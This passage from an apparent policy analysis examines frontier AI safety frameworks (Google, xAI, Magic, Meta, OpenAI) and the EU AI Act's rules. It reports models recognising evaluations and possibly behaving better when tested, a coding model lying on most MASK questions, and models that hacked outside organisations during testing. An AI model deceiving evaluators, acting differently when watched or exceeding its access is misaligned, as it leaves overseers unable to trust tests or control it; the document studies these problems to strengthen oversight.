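For an attack on well-defended software, the precursors might be finding an unknown flaw, turning a flaw into a working attack, combining several attacks, and choosing a target without instructions. If every developer tested for the same four, a government could see that one company's models had two and another's had three, which is more specific than learning that a model has passed an alert threshold. In an earlier paper, from 2024, Pistillo and his colleague Charlotte Stix suggested sorting precursors into zones by how close they are to a red line. Developers would report each precursor to a government AI safety institute as soon as internal tests revealed it, before release. Outsiders would then get notice, which Google's alerts have mostly not given them.

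The proposal has difficulties. A model may acquire the last two components at once, in which case the list gives little warning. Standards bodies usually need years to agree on a text, and developers could train models against, or around, a published list of components. Pistillo also wants precursors to replace capability thresholds. Precursors show that a developer is getting closer, but someone still has to decide where it must stop, and in his scheme that decision would rest largely on safety cases, which the developers write.

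### Alerts that always end in release

Google released all four of the Gemini models described above that reached an alert in 2025 and early 2026. If a company would release a model whether or not it reached an alert, the alert by definition does not help the company decide on release, because a signal helps with a decision only if it could change the outcome.

Four cases are too few to show that no value would lead Google to hold back a model. A careful company that holds back one in five of the models that reach an alert would still release four in a row 41 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), while a careless company that never holds any back would always do so. If Google was equally likely at the start to be either kind of company, four releases raise the probability that it is careless to about 71 percent, and ten would raise it to 90 percent. But since the alert sits below the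 danger level, a careful company might well hold back only one model in twenty, and then four releases would raise the probability from 50 to just 55 percent.

The alert can also affect more than the release. After the first one, Google said it would test more often and speed up work on its safeguards, which was worthwhile if it did. But Google might have done the same work on the same schedule anyway, because it had commercial reasons to keep its models from helping hackers, and in that case the alert would have been nearly useless.

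The framework lets Google update the threshold, which strengthens the sceptic's case. A false alarm is a good reason to recalibrate, and Google may do so only while a model remains distant from the CCL. But Thiokol's engineers also had calculations to support each increase in the erosion they would accept. The framework does not require Google to publish the old threshold, the new one or the evidence for the change.

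Google could answer much of this by publishing, with each alert, the score that triggered it and the result that would have led Google to withhold the model.

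## Benchmark cut-offs and outcome tests: xAI, Magic and Meta

Google removed most of the numbers from its danger levels in 2025 and 2026. Two other developers had started with numerical thresholds. xAI, which makes the Grok models, set maximum test scores for releasing a model. Magic, a startup that builds AI for programmers, set a score at which it would have to start testing for dangerous abilities. Meta tried to make its limit precise by describing the catastrophes that a model must not make possible.

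### xAI's cut-offs

In February 2025 xAI (2025) published a draft policy with example cut-offs for six public benchmarks. The company would treat its safeguards as adequate only if Grok's scores stayed within these cut-offs. The last column of the table shows how Grok 4 later scored without safeguards, according to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) and, for ProtocolQA, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

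| Benchmark | What it tests | Example cut-off | Comparison score in the draft | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Solving problems in virology lab work | 15% | 22.1% (expert virologists) | 60% |
| WMDP-Bio | Knowledge related to bioweapons | 65% | 82.2% (GPT-4) | 87% |
| ProtocolQA | Repairing faulty lab protocols | 50% | 79% (human experts) | 76% |
| BioLP-bench | Finding the mistake in a lab protocol | 20% | 38.4% (human experts) | 47% |
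| Cybench | Hacking challenges | 30% | 35% (best model of 2024) | 43% |
| WMDP-Cyber | Knowledge related to cyberattacks | 50% | 55.3% (GPT-4) | 79% |

All six cut-offs were lower than scores that human experts or older models had already reached. They make sense only for a model that has its safeguards on and refuses most of the questions. But a working biologist might ask many of these questions, so a model that got its virology score down to 15 percent by refusing would be of little use to virologists. Grok 4 exceeded all six cut-offs. This did not break a promise, because the figures were only examples and xAI had tested the model without safeguards. The draft also allowed xAI to release a model that failed a benchmark if the benefits outweighed the risks, for instance because the model would help defenders more than attackers.

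xAI (2025) dropped the six capability cut-offs from the final framework, dated 20 August, and set two limits on how a model behaves. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, from a test that xAI had built with the biosecurity group SecureBio. It also had to be dishonest on fewer than half of the questions in MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure. xAI called these its "risk acceptance criteria" for deployment. They were stop conditions on release, and far more exact than anything in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

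MASK has 1,000 questions. The tester puts the model in a situation where lying would be advantageous and records its answer, then finds out separately what the model believes. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it.

Grok 4 passed because it was dishonest on 43 percent of the questions, below the 50 percent limit. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated six days after the framework, reports 71.9 percent for a new model aimed at programmers, which xAI released even though it exceeded the limit. With 1,000 questions, the standard error near 50 percent is about 1.6 percentage points, so chance cannot explain a result almost 22 points above the limit.

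The company suggested that its safety training might have raised the score by teaching the model to answer every request that showed no clear intent to do something prohibited. It expected few people to use a coding model as a general assistant, and concluded that the result was not a serious concern. A LessWrong post, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, objects that the limit has no exception for particular uses, and questions why coding agents should be excluded from the risk of losing control of AI. The question is fair, since an agent that writes and runs code can do more on its own than a chatbot can.

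xAI may still have been right that the score was harmless, because MASK is a poor measure of danger. But then the company had chosen a limit it did not believe in, and said so only after a model had failed it. One advantage of a number is that the breach is hard to dispute. Anyone can see that 71.9 is more than 50, whereas the experts who thought OpenAI had crossed its Critical line in July 2026 had to argue about the meaning of "all severity levels".

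### From pass mark to indicator

xAI (2025) kept both limits in a revision dated 30 December. xAI (2026) then removed them from the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, which has no named benchmarks and no numerical cut-offs. xAI still refers to thresholds and safety margins, but the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". In one respect the new text is stricter. xAI now commits to continue developing a model, as well as releasing it, only if it finds the risks acceptable, while METR had found only deployment conditions in its policy in 2025.

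The framework does not include a reason for the change. One possible motive is legal. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes, and a violation is easier to prove when the framework sets a number than when it relies on judgement. This is a guess, and the December version is evidence against it, because xAI wrote that version to comply with the California law and kept the numbers.

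| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty on MASK | Limit in xAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | Below 50% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | 71.9% | Below 50% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27%, on a modified version | Below 50% |
| Grok 4.5 | Summer 2026 | 0.67%, with new grading | No number |
| Grok 4.6 | August 2026 | 1.9%, with new grading | No number |

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, published under the name xAI now also uses, describes its MASK result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". Within a few months, the test had changed from a stop condition to a warning indicator. The new grading also no longer counts an answer as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. This is a sensible correction, but it means the fall in the MASK result from 27 percent to 0.67 percent can't be taken as a fortyfold gain in honesty.

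SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) places the model below the June framework's safety thresholds for "dual-use" knowledge, which has both harmless and harmful applications. Outsiders cannot check this because the framework gives no scores to compare it with. Without safeguards, Grok 4.6 scored 67.4 percent on the virology test, about three times the experts' average and more than four times the draft's cut-off.

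xAI's results on refusing dangerous requests are better. With all its safeguards on, Grok 4.5 refused 97.9 percent of dangerous biology questions and 96.7 percent of dangerous chemistry questions, and Grok 4.6 refused all of them. Both models would have met the old 1-in-20 limit if these questions are comparable to the original ones.

### Magic's programming score

Magic's *AGI Readiness Policy*, which METR cited in a 2024 comparison of frameworks, used a benchmark score to trigger further testing. If a Magic model scored above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, the company had to add a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations to its policy before it developed the model much further or released it to the public. If the evaluations were not ready by then, Magic would halt development until they were. The company also used its own private benchmarks.

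The score was therefore a warning indicator backed by a stop condition. This suited a small company like Magic, which could put off expensive biology tests until they were likely to detect a dangerous capability. Programming skill is weak evidence that a model could help make bioweapons, but a model that is weak at programming is probably weak in general.

Other developers soon passed the cut-off. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported a score of about 66 percent for R1, a model that anyone could download. The 50 percent cut-off could still be a reasonable choice, since a trigger for testing should come early. Magic does not seem to have published a LiveCodeBench score for any of its models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rule took effect.

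### What "uniquely" does to Meta's limit

Meta's first framework, from February 2025, started with a list of catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of known biological and chemical weapons to people with little or moderate skill. For each outcome, Meta wrote threat scenarios that described step by step how someone might bring it about. It also identified the abilities a model would need to help. In version 1.1, Meta set its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios.

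Meta would then rate the model moderate, high or critical. It would rate a model high if the model gave significant help with a scenario, and would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk. It would rate a model critical, and stop development, if the model would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the commitment very high-level and considers the cyber threshold very high.

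This approach avoids some of the problems with benchmarks. The limit does not become outdated as models score higher on exams, and a developer cannot meet it by training a model on the test. But someone has to judge what an attacker could do with the model and, because of the word "uniquely", what the attacker could do without it.

Suppose Meta and a rival each finish a model that would let a small group carry out the same attack. Neither model is unique, because the group could use the other one, so on a strict reading Meta does not have to stop, and neither would a rival with the same rule. The rule binds only the first developer to reach a dangerous ability, and only until another developer catches up. The uniqueness condition thus works as a competitor clause, but without the public announcement that OpenAI requires of itself before invoking its own.

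Risk can go uncounted when each company measures only what its own model adds to a world that already contains the other's. For example, the yearly chance of a certain attack might be 1 percent with neither model, 3 percent with either one alone, and 3.5 percent with both. Each company would then find that its model adds half a percentage point, for a combined count of one point, although the two models together raise the risk by 2.5 points.

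Meta's test is easier to defend when the rival's model is freely available and cannot be withdrawn, because stopping would then set Meta back considerably and prevent very little. The defence is weaker if the rival guards its model well, because attackers could not get the same help from it and Meta's model would still add something. The strength of the defence therefore depends largely on whether Meta compares what the models can do or what an attacker could actually obtain from them. This matters especially because Meta has publicly released the weights of many of its models and cannot recall them.

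On 8 April 2026, Meta replaced the framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes as more rigorous. The new framework still sets thresholds by outcomes. It adds loss of control to the two existing risk areas, cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks.

Meta first applied it to its model Muse Spark. In the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the residual risk acceptable for use inside its own assistant, Meta AI. It tested the next version, Muse Spark 1.1, with outside developers in mind, because they would be able to build their own agents on it. Outcome tests have to take account of who can use a model and how, which is one of their strengths. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* also compares the model with others of similar ability, so rivals' models still play some part in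 the assessment.

### How a number can fail

The most basic failure is using a benchmark that does not measure the danger. xAI used MASK to limit the risk of losing control of a model. But a model could pass while lying on 49 percent of the questions, and a perfectly honest model could still be able to break into a power grid. The LessWrong critic calls xAI's thresholds "near-meaningless" for this reason. The restricted-question limit was more directly related to the harm, because it measured whether the model gave out information that xAI wanted to withhold.

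A second problem is saturation, where most models score near the top of a test and it can no longer separate them. On WMDP-Bio, GPT-4 scored 82 percent, Grok 4.5 scored 90.9 and the more capable Grok 4.6 scored 90.0. All three would exceed a limit of 65 percent, and models might never reach a limit of 95. Once a test is saturated, the developer has to replace it, as Google did with its hacking challenges, and also gets to choose a new limit.

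Contamination occurs when the questions and answers of a public test end up in a model's training data. OpenAI worried about this when Astra got a perfect score on known software flaws. LiveCodeBench dates its problems so that testers can use only those published after a model's training. Memorised answers make a model look more able than it is, which is an error on the side of caution if high scores trigger the limit. On an honesty test, they would make the model look safer than it is.

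Deliberate training can have a similar effect. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that training the model to be honest reduced deception. Developers should train for honesty, but if the training resembles the test, the score will improve more than the model's honesty elsewhere, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

Results also depend on how hard testers try to draw out a model's abilities. Grok 4 scored 60 percent on the virology questions through the API and 71 percent in the consumer app, probably because the app gave it tools such as web search. A cut-off of 65 percent would have blocked the app but not the API. A rule therefore has to specify the tools and instructions used in testing as well as the score.

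Sometimes the test does not fit the product. xAI released Grok 4.20 in a single-agent version and a multi-agent version. It did not report a MASK score for the multi-agent version because the test has to replace instructions that the agents need. The 50 percent limit was still in force, but xAI released that version without a published score to compare with it.

### Models that recognise a test

All of these rules assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. xAI found that Grok 4.20 voiced such a suspicion in 9 percent of its audits, but warned that a model can notice a test without mentioning it. The two figures come from different tests, so they are not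 directly comparable.

The 96 percent figure means that testers had very few cases in which Mythos 5.2 did not consider that it might be in a test, and so little evidence of how it acts when it believes the situation is real. The figure is not evidence that the model hid anything, because a model can consider that possibility without behaving differently.

A model might do something seriously harmful in 10 percent of real situations of a certain type, but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test cases, it will misbehave in about 0.4 percent of test cases overall (0.10 × 0.04). It would then pass a rule that forbids release above 1 percent, although its real rate is ten times that limit. More test cases would only make the 0.4 percent estimate more precise. A wider safety margin would help only if somebody knew how much the tests understated the real rate.

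Misbehaviour by a model that suspects it is being tested is strong evidence against the model, so a rule that stops a release after a bad result still works. But a rule that permits a release after a good result is much weaker than it used to be. Developers can respond by making tests more realistic, as xAI says it is trying to do, and by comparing test results with monitored behaviour in actual use. However, a stop condition that depends on monitoring takes effect only after people have started using the model. A "cannot rule out" rule like Anthropic's old one would instead require more safeguards before release if the developer could not trust its tests.

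### Grading the policies

Outsiders have tried to measure how good these policies are. In 2024 Jide Alaga, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a rubric with seven criteria, each graded from A to F, but did not apply it to any company. The largest assessment so far is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria and published a supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each score.

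The criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the process. Anthropic scored highest overall at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. The researchers concede that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, which is the greatest risk it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity of harm. Most used unmeasurable terms such as "severe" or "acceptable". SaferAI recommends that a company first state its tolerance, then pair an indicator of risk, such as a virology score, with an indicator of control, such as the share of dangerous questions the model refuses. The company should then show that meeting the control target keeps the risk within its tolerance. xAI did not justify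 its August 2025 limits this way. It published a limit of 1 in 20 for restricted questions but did not explain why that was safe enough and 1 in 10 was not.

The researchers also found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could lower standards across the industry, as in the example of Meta and its rival. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a broader set of ratings, found that the leading companies' updated frameworks still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds. The institute advised Anthropic to adopt thresholds that are quantitative and "risk-tied". Tying a threshold to risk is harder than making it quantitative, and a limit like xAI's on MASK is only quantitative.

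SaferAI's scores warrant some caution. Siméon Campos, one of the researchers, was also lead author of the risk management framework that supplied the criteria, so a company that disagrees with SaferAI about good practice will score badly. The scoring also involves judgement and measures whether a commitment is present more than how good it is.

A larger limitation is that these scores grade a company's documents rather than its conduct. A reader grading xAI's framework in August 2025 would have found two exact release limits, a rare strength, in the same week that xAI reported a model well over one of them. A score can also understate a company's caution. In 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 for failing an alignment standard that is not in its published framework, and someone grading the framework would have given it no credit for that decision. Scores can also become outdated when policies change.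 Anthropic scored 34 percent while its policy still contained the promise to pause, which it deleted less than three months later.

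## Bans and risk tiers in the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

xAI could drop its numerical limits, and Anthropic its promise to pause, because no outsider had to agree. A company that sells AI in the European Union cannot amend the AI Act, the EU's general law on the technology, which came into force in August 2024. The Act forbids some uses of AI outright. It treats the most capable general-purpose models differently, requiring their developers to assess and reduce the risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how they can do so. The Code contains a stop condition, but each developer chooses the level of risk at which it applies.

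### The prohibited practices

Article 5 of the Act lists ten prohibited practices. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025 and two since 2 December 2026. A company that breaks any of them can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Prohibited practice | Main condition or exception |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | Applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
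| Exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation | The same |
| Scoring people on their social behaviour or character | Applies only if the score leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting |
| Predicting whether a person will commit a crime | Applies only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Building face databases by untargeted scraping | None |
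| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Allows medical and safety uses |
| Inferring race, religion, politics or sexuality from biometric data | Allows the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired data |
| Identifying people live in public places for law enforcement | Allows three uses |
| Making realistic intimate images of identifiable people | Allows images made with consent, and general systems with adequate safeguards |
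| Making child sexual abuse material | Allows general systems with adequate safeguards, and lawful police work and safety testing |

According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the final law has more prohibitions than the European Commission first proposed. Slides on the 2021 proposal, published by the Council of the EU, described three of the original bans as absolute and listed biometric identification separately. In the current text, only the ban on untargeted scraping has no further condition, and lawyers can still argue about what "untargeted" means.

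The bans also concern what people do with AI, whereas the developers' thresholds concern what a model can do. Article 5 does not forbid a company to build or sell a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. That danger falls under the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

### Live facial recognition

A real-time biometric system compares people in a public place with a database as they walk past, or after a short delay. Police may use one only where strictly necessary for one of three purposes: to search for missing people or specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; or to find the suspect in a serious crime. *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices* limits the third purpose to listed offences with a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

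The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that each member state chooses whether to permit these exceptions. Where they are permitted, the police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database, and get permission from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency they can start using the system first and apply within 24 hours, but if the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data. The American rule on failing banks also requires another body's consent for an exception.

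The ban on real-time biometric identification by police has gaps. Article 5 doesn't cover police who record a crowd and identify people from the footage the next day. The Act permits this as a high-risk use, subject to conditions that EU lawmakers have postponed until December 2027. It also counts short delays as real-time so that police can't evade the ban by waiting a moment, but it doesn't define how long a short delay is. Each country decides whether its public authorities can be fined, so police forces may never face the 7 percent penalty.

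In March 2025, weeks after the Article 5 ban took effect, Hungary's parliament passed a law that let the government prohibit Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Attendance was a petty offence punishable by a fine, and none of the three exceptions to the ban covers such offences. Civil liberties groups argued that the law breached Article 5, but this depended on whether police would identify marchers quickly enough for the identification to count as real-time. A very large crowd marched in Budapest that June anyway, and the police later announced that they would not pursue the participants, which left the meaning of "real-time" largely untested.

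### A presumption at 10^25 operations

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24, operations, which is just below the threshold. Using 17 trillion tokens would raise the total to about 1.02 × 10^25 and put the model over the threshold.

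The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. It can try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by arguing that its model is an exception, for example because it performs far worse than the most advanced models. The developer has to substantiate the argument, and the Commission decides whether to accept it. The Commission may also designate a model below 10^25 as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold, as the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains.

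This makes the threshold harder to game than a fixed cut-off. A developer that stops training at 9 × 10^24 FLOP gains little, but only if the Commission notices how capable the model is. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), the threshold captured every frontier model at the time and might later change.

The presumption at 10^25 operations is a warning indicator because crossing that threshold triggers duties under Article 55 but does not require the developer to stop. The developer must test the model, including through adversarial attacks, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against intruders. The Act does not specify what level of systemic risk is unacceptable.

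### How a signatory decides whether to go ahead

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) details the procedure. Independent experts wrote it for the Commission and published the final text on 10 July 2025.

A signatory first identifies the risks of its model, which must include weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each of these it defines systemic risk tiers, which must be measurable, refer to the model's capabilities, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. It also writes acceptance criteria, which explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Before release it tests the model, estimates the risk with safeguards in place, and compares the result with the criteria.

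A developer must include a safety margin when it compares a model with its risk tiers. Suppose its tier for cyberattacks begins when a model solves 50 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and a new model solves 42 percent. If outside experts have previously scored 10 points higher with the developer's models than its own testers did, a 10-point margin would raise the new model's score to 52 percent, and the developer would treat it as having reached the tier. The margin must also allow for improvements after the test and for users who get around the safeguards. The Code does not set the size of the margin.

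The signatory may proceed if it finds each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise it may not develop, release or use the model further until it has made the risks acceptable. It must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes this as part of an "always on" approach, with lighter tests throughout a model's life and a full assessment just before release.

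This is a stop condition, and it covers development as well as release. However, it depends on residual risk, and the company both sets the acceptable level and judges whether the model meets it. There is no limit on the number of rounds of safeguards and reassessment, so a developer can repeat them until it gets the answer it wants. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that companies can't adjust their tolerance just before a release, because they have to define the tiers and criteria in advance. That holds only if the criteria don't change, and a signatory may revise its framework. It has to send the new version to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but it doesn't need the office's consent.

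### What changed between the drafts

The experts published three drafts before the final text. The first, from November 2024, was an outline with many open questions. Under it, each developer would sort risks by severity and describe the conditions under which it would not go ahead. The second, from December, was more detailed and added performance indicators. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, refined the commitments again after comments from companies and other groups.

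Lexis+, a legal information service, reported that the draft Code current in spring 2025 had developers separate risks into acceptable and unacceptable tiers. The final Code requires tiers and a method for using them, but no longer requires developers to name a tier as unacceptable. METR wrote a sample framework for each version. The sample for the third draft has a part on "Known unacceptable risks", while the sample for the final Code (METR, 2025) instead has a "Risk acceptance determination" and estimated timelines for reaching higher tiers.

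A policy written for the third draft would have named the tier at which a model became unacceptable, giving outsiders something definite to compare with the model's test results. Under the final Code, a policy may state only that the company will decide. The loss is limited, because the draft also allowed safeguards to make a risk acceptable.

The first draft of the Code, published in November 2024, would have had each developer write its own conditions for stopping. The final Code, published in July 2025, requires that a signatory proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable. The drafters therefore strengthened the prohibition and gave developers more freedom over what triggers it.

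### Who signed

By August 2025, signatories of the whole Code included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

Meta is still bound by the Act, though it refused to sign the Code. Article 55 applies to every developer of a model with systemic risk on the EU market, and those that have not signed must show in some other way that they comply. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, points out that only harmonised technical standards, not a signature on the Code, create a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission had not yet requested any such standards for general-purpose models.

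xAI's case shows how little the word "measurable" may require, since its current framework has no numerical limits. The company may have given the AI Office numbers that it left out of the public version, since the Code allows developers to publish only a summary. If it did not, the office has grounds to ask how anyone could measure whether a Grok model had reached a tier.

### OpenAI's translation of the duties

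In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which is separate from Microsoft's policy of the same title. It serves as both the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the Code and OpenAI's compliance document for SB 53, a California law. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework continues alongside it.

| What the Code asks for | What OpenAI's text provides |
|---|---|
| Measurable tiers for the four compulsory risks | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and none for manipulation |
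| Criteria for an acceptable risk | "Acceptable levels", without saying which tier or score would exceed them |
| A safety margin | "Appropriate safety margins", without a size |
| No further development, release or use while a risk is unacceptable | No deployment without further safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| An estimate of when the developer will reach a higher tier | Nothing in the public text |
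| Updates to the framework | A changelog within 30 days of a material update |

OpenAI's prohibition is narrower than the Code's. Its framework explicitly forbids deployment when the residual risk is too high. On development, it says only that a model "may be approved for continued development and internal use" when the risk is acceptable, without stating what happens when it isn't. The framework applies mainly to models that OpenAI has deployed outside the company, though it also covers some internal use where a model might get around human oversight.

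OpenAI defines its risk tiers more concretely than the process for deciding whether a model has reached one. A model is in Tier 2 for weapons if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningfully more help in creating a known biological or chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did. It is in Tier 3 if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI sets scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached a tier, but its finding "reflects a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The scores therefore serve as warning indicators in a procedure that is supposed to produce a yes-or-no answer.

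OpenAI also says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. It gives this as an example of past caution and does not promise to do it again, so the passage is less binding than Anthropic's old rule was.

OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. That may be right for influence campaigns, which depend on how thousands of accounts use a model. But manipulation is one of the Code's four compulsory risks, and the Code lets developers replace tiers with other criteria only for risks outside those four. OpenAI's public text, at least, appears not to meet this requirement.

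Tier 3 for cyberattacks, the highest tier in the May text, uses almost the same words as the Critical threshold that OpenAI said Astra had reached in September. The Code requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI would need to add a fourth to assess Astra under the Code. To write it, the company would have to describe a cyber capability beyond Astra's, and that description would be more useful to outsiders than another assurance that the safeguards are sufficient.

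The amendment procedure also has a gap. OpenAI sends material changes, with a written justification, to a safety committee of its board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is more scrutiny than many voluntary policies provide for. But OpenAI has 30 days to publish the changelog, so it could loosen a tier, release a model under the new wording, and tell the public a few weeks later.

### The 2026 amendments

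In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), part of a wider effort to simplify digital regulation. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. According to the legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months, added two bans, and rolled back nothing already in force.

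The delay covers systems used in areas such as recruitment, policing and credit scoring, whose rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the amendment moved it to 2 December 2027. Rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved to August 2028. The official reason was that the technical standards that companies needed were late. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard. Companies that had paid to be ready on time gained nothing from it, and they may doubt that the new date will hold.

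Lawmakers expanded the bans while postponing the graded duties. This is some evidence that prohibitions hold up better politically, but the comparison is unfair because a company can obey a ban on social scoring by not doing it, whereas the high-risk duties require documentation, testing and standards that did not exist.

The new bans cover sexual images of identifiable people made without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the main clauses, which read like bright lines and work that way for systems built to produce such material. According to the omnibus, the ban applies to a general image generator only if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently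 reduce" the likelihood of such output.

A popular generator that blocks 99.9 percent of a million attempts to make illegal images still produces 1,000 of them. Whether its provider has broken the law depends on what other companies achieve and how quickly the provider corrects the failures it finds. Lawmakers had a reason to avoid an absolute rule, which would probably have removed every general image generator from the market. But the EU's newest prohibition now relies on the same judgement as OpenAI's release rule, and both use the word "sufficiently". Under the EU prohibition, however, a regulator or a court can overrule the company's judgement.

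### The AI Office's first cases

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff a few days before the powers began.

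The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies in the EU, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

That summer's break-ins were the first test of the rules. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No stated condition requires the Commission to use this power. European ministers had similar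 discretion over fines for excessive deficits in 2003.

On 9 October the European Commission convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on loss of control. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Office asked leading developers about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models.

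By 6 December the Commission had not announced formal proceedings. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The main legal obstacle is that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and an accidental escape does not fit that description well.

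If the exemption applies, the Commission's legal powers begin at about the time of release, after the developer has trained the model and used it internally. For unreleased models, the Code's rule against developing a model with unacceptable risks would then depend mostly on signatories' willingness to follow it.

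## From deployment bans to disclosure duties in US bills

The EU put its rule against proceeding with an unacceptably risky model into a voluntary code. Legislators in California and New York each passed a bill that would have made a similar rule binding by forbidding the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. California's governor vetoed that state's bill, and New York's governor signed the other on condition that lawmakers rewrite it. Both states ended up requiring developers to publish their safety policies and follow them. The federal government has no such statute, but in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to take two models off the market.

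### California's vetoed ban

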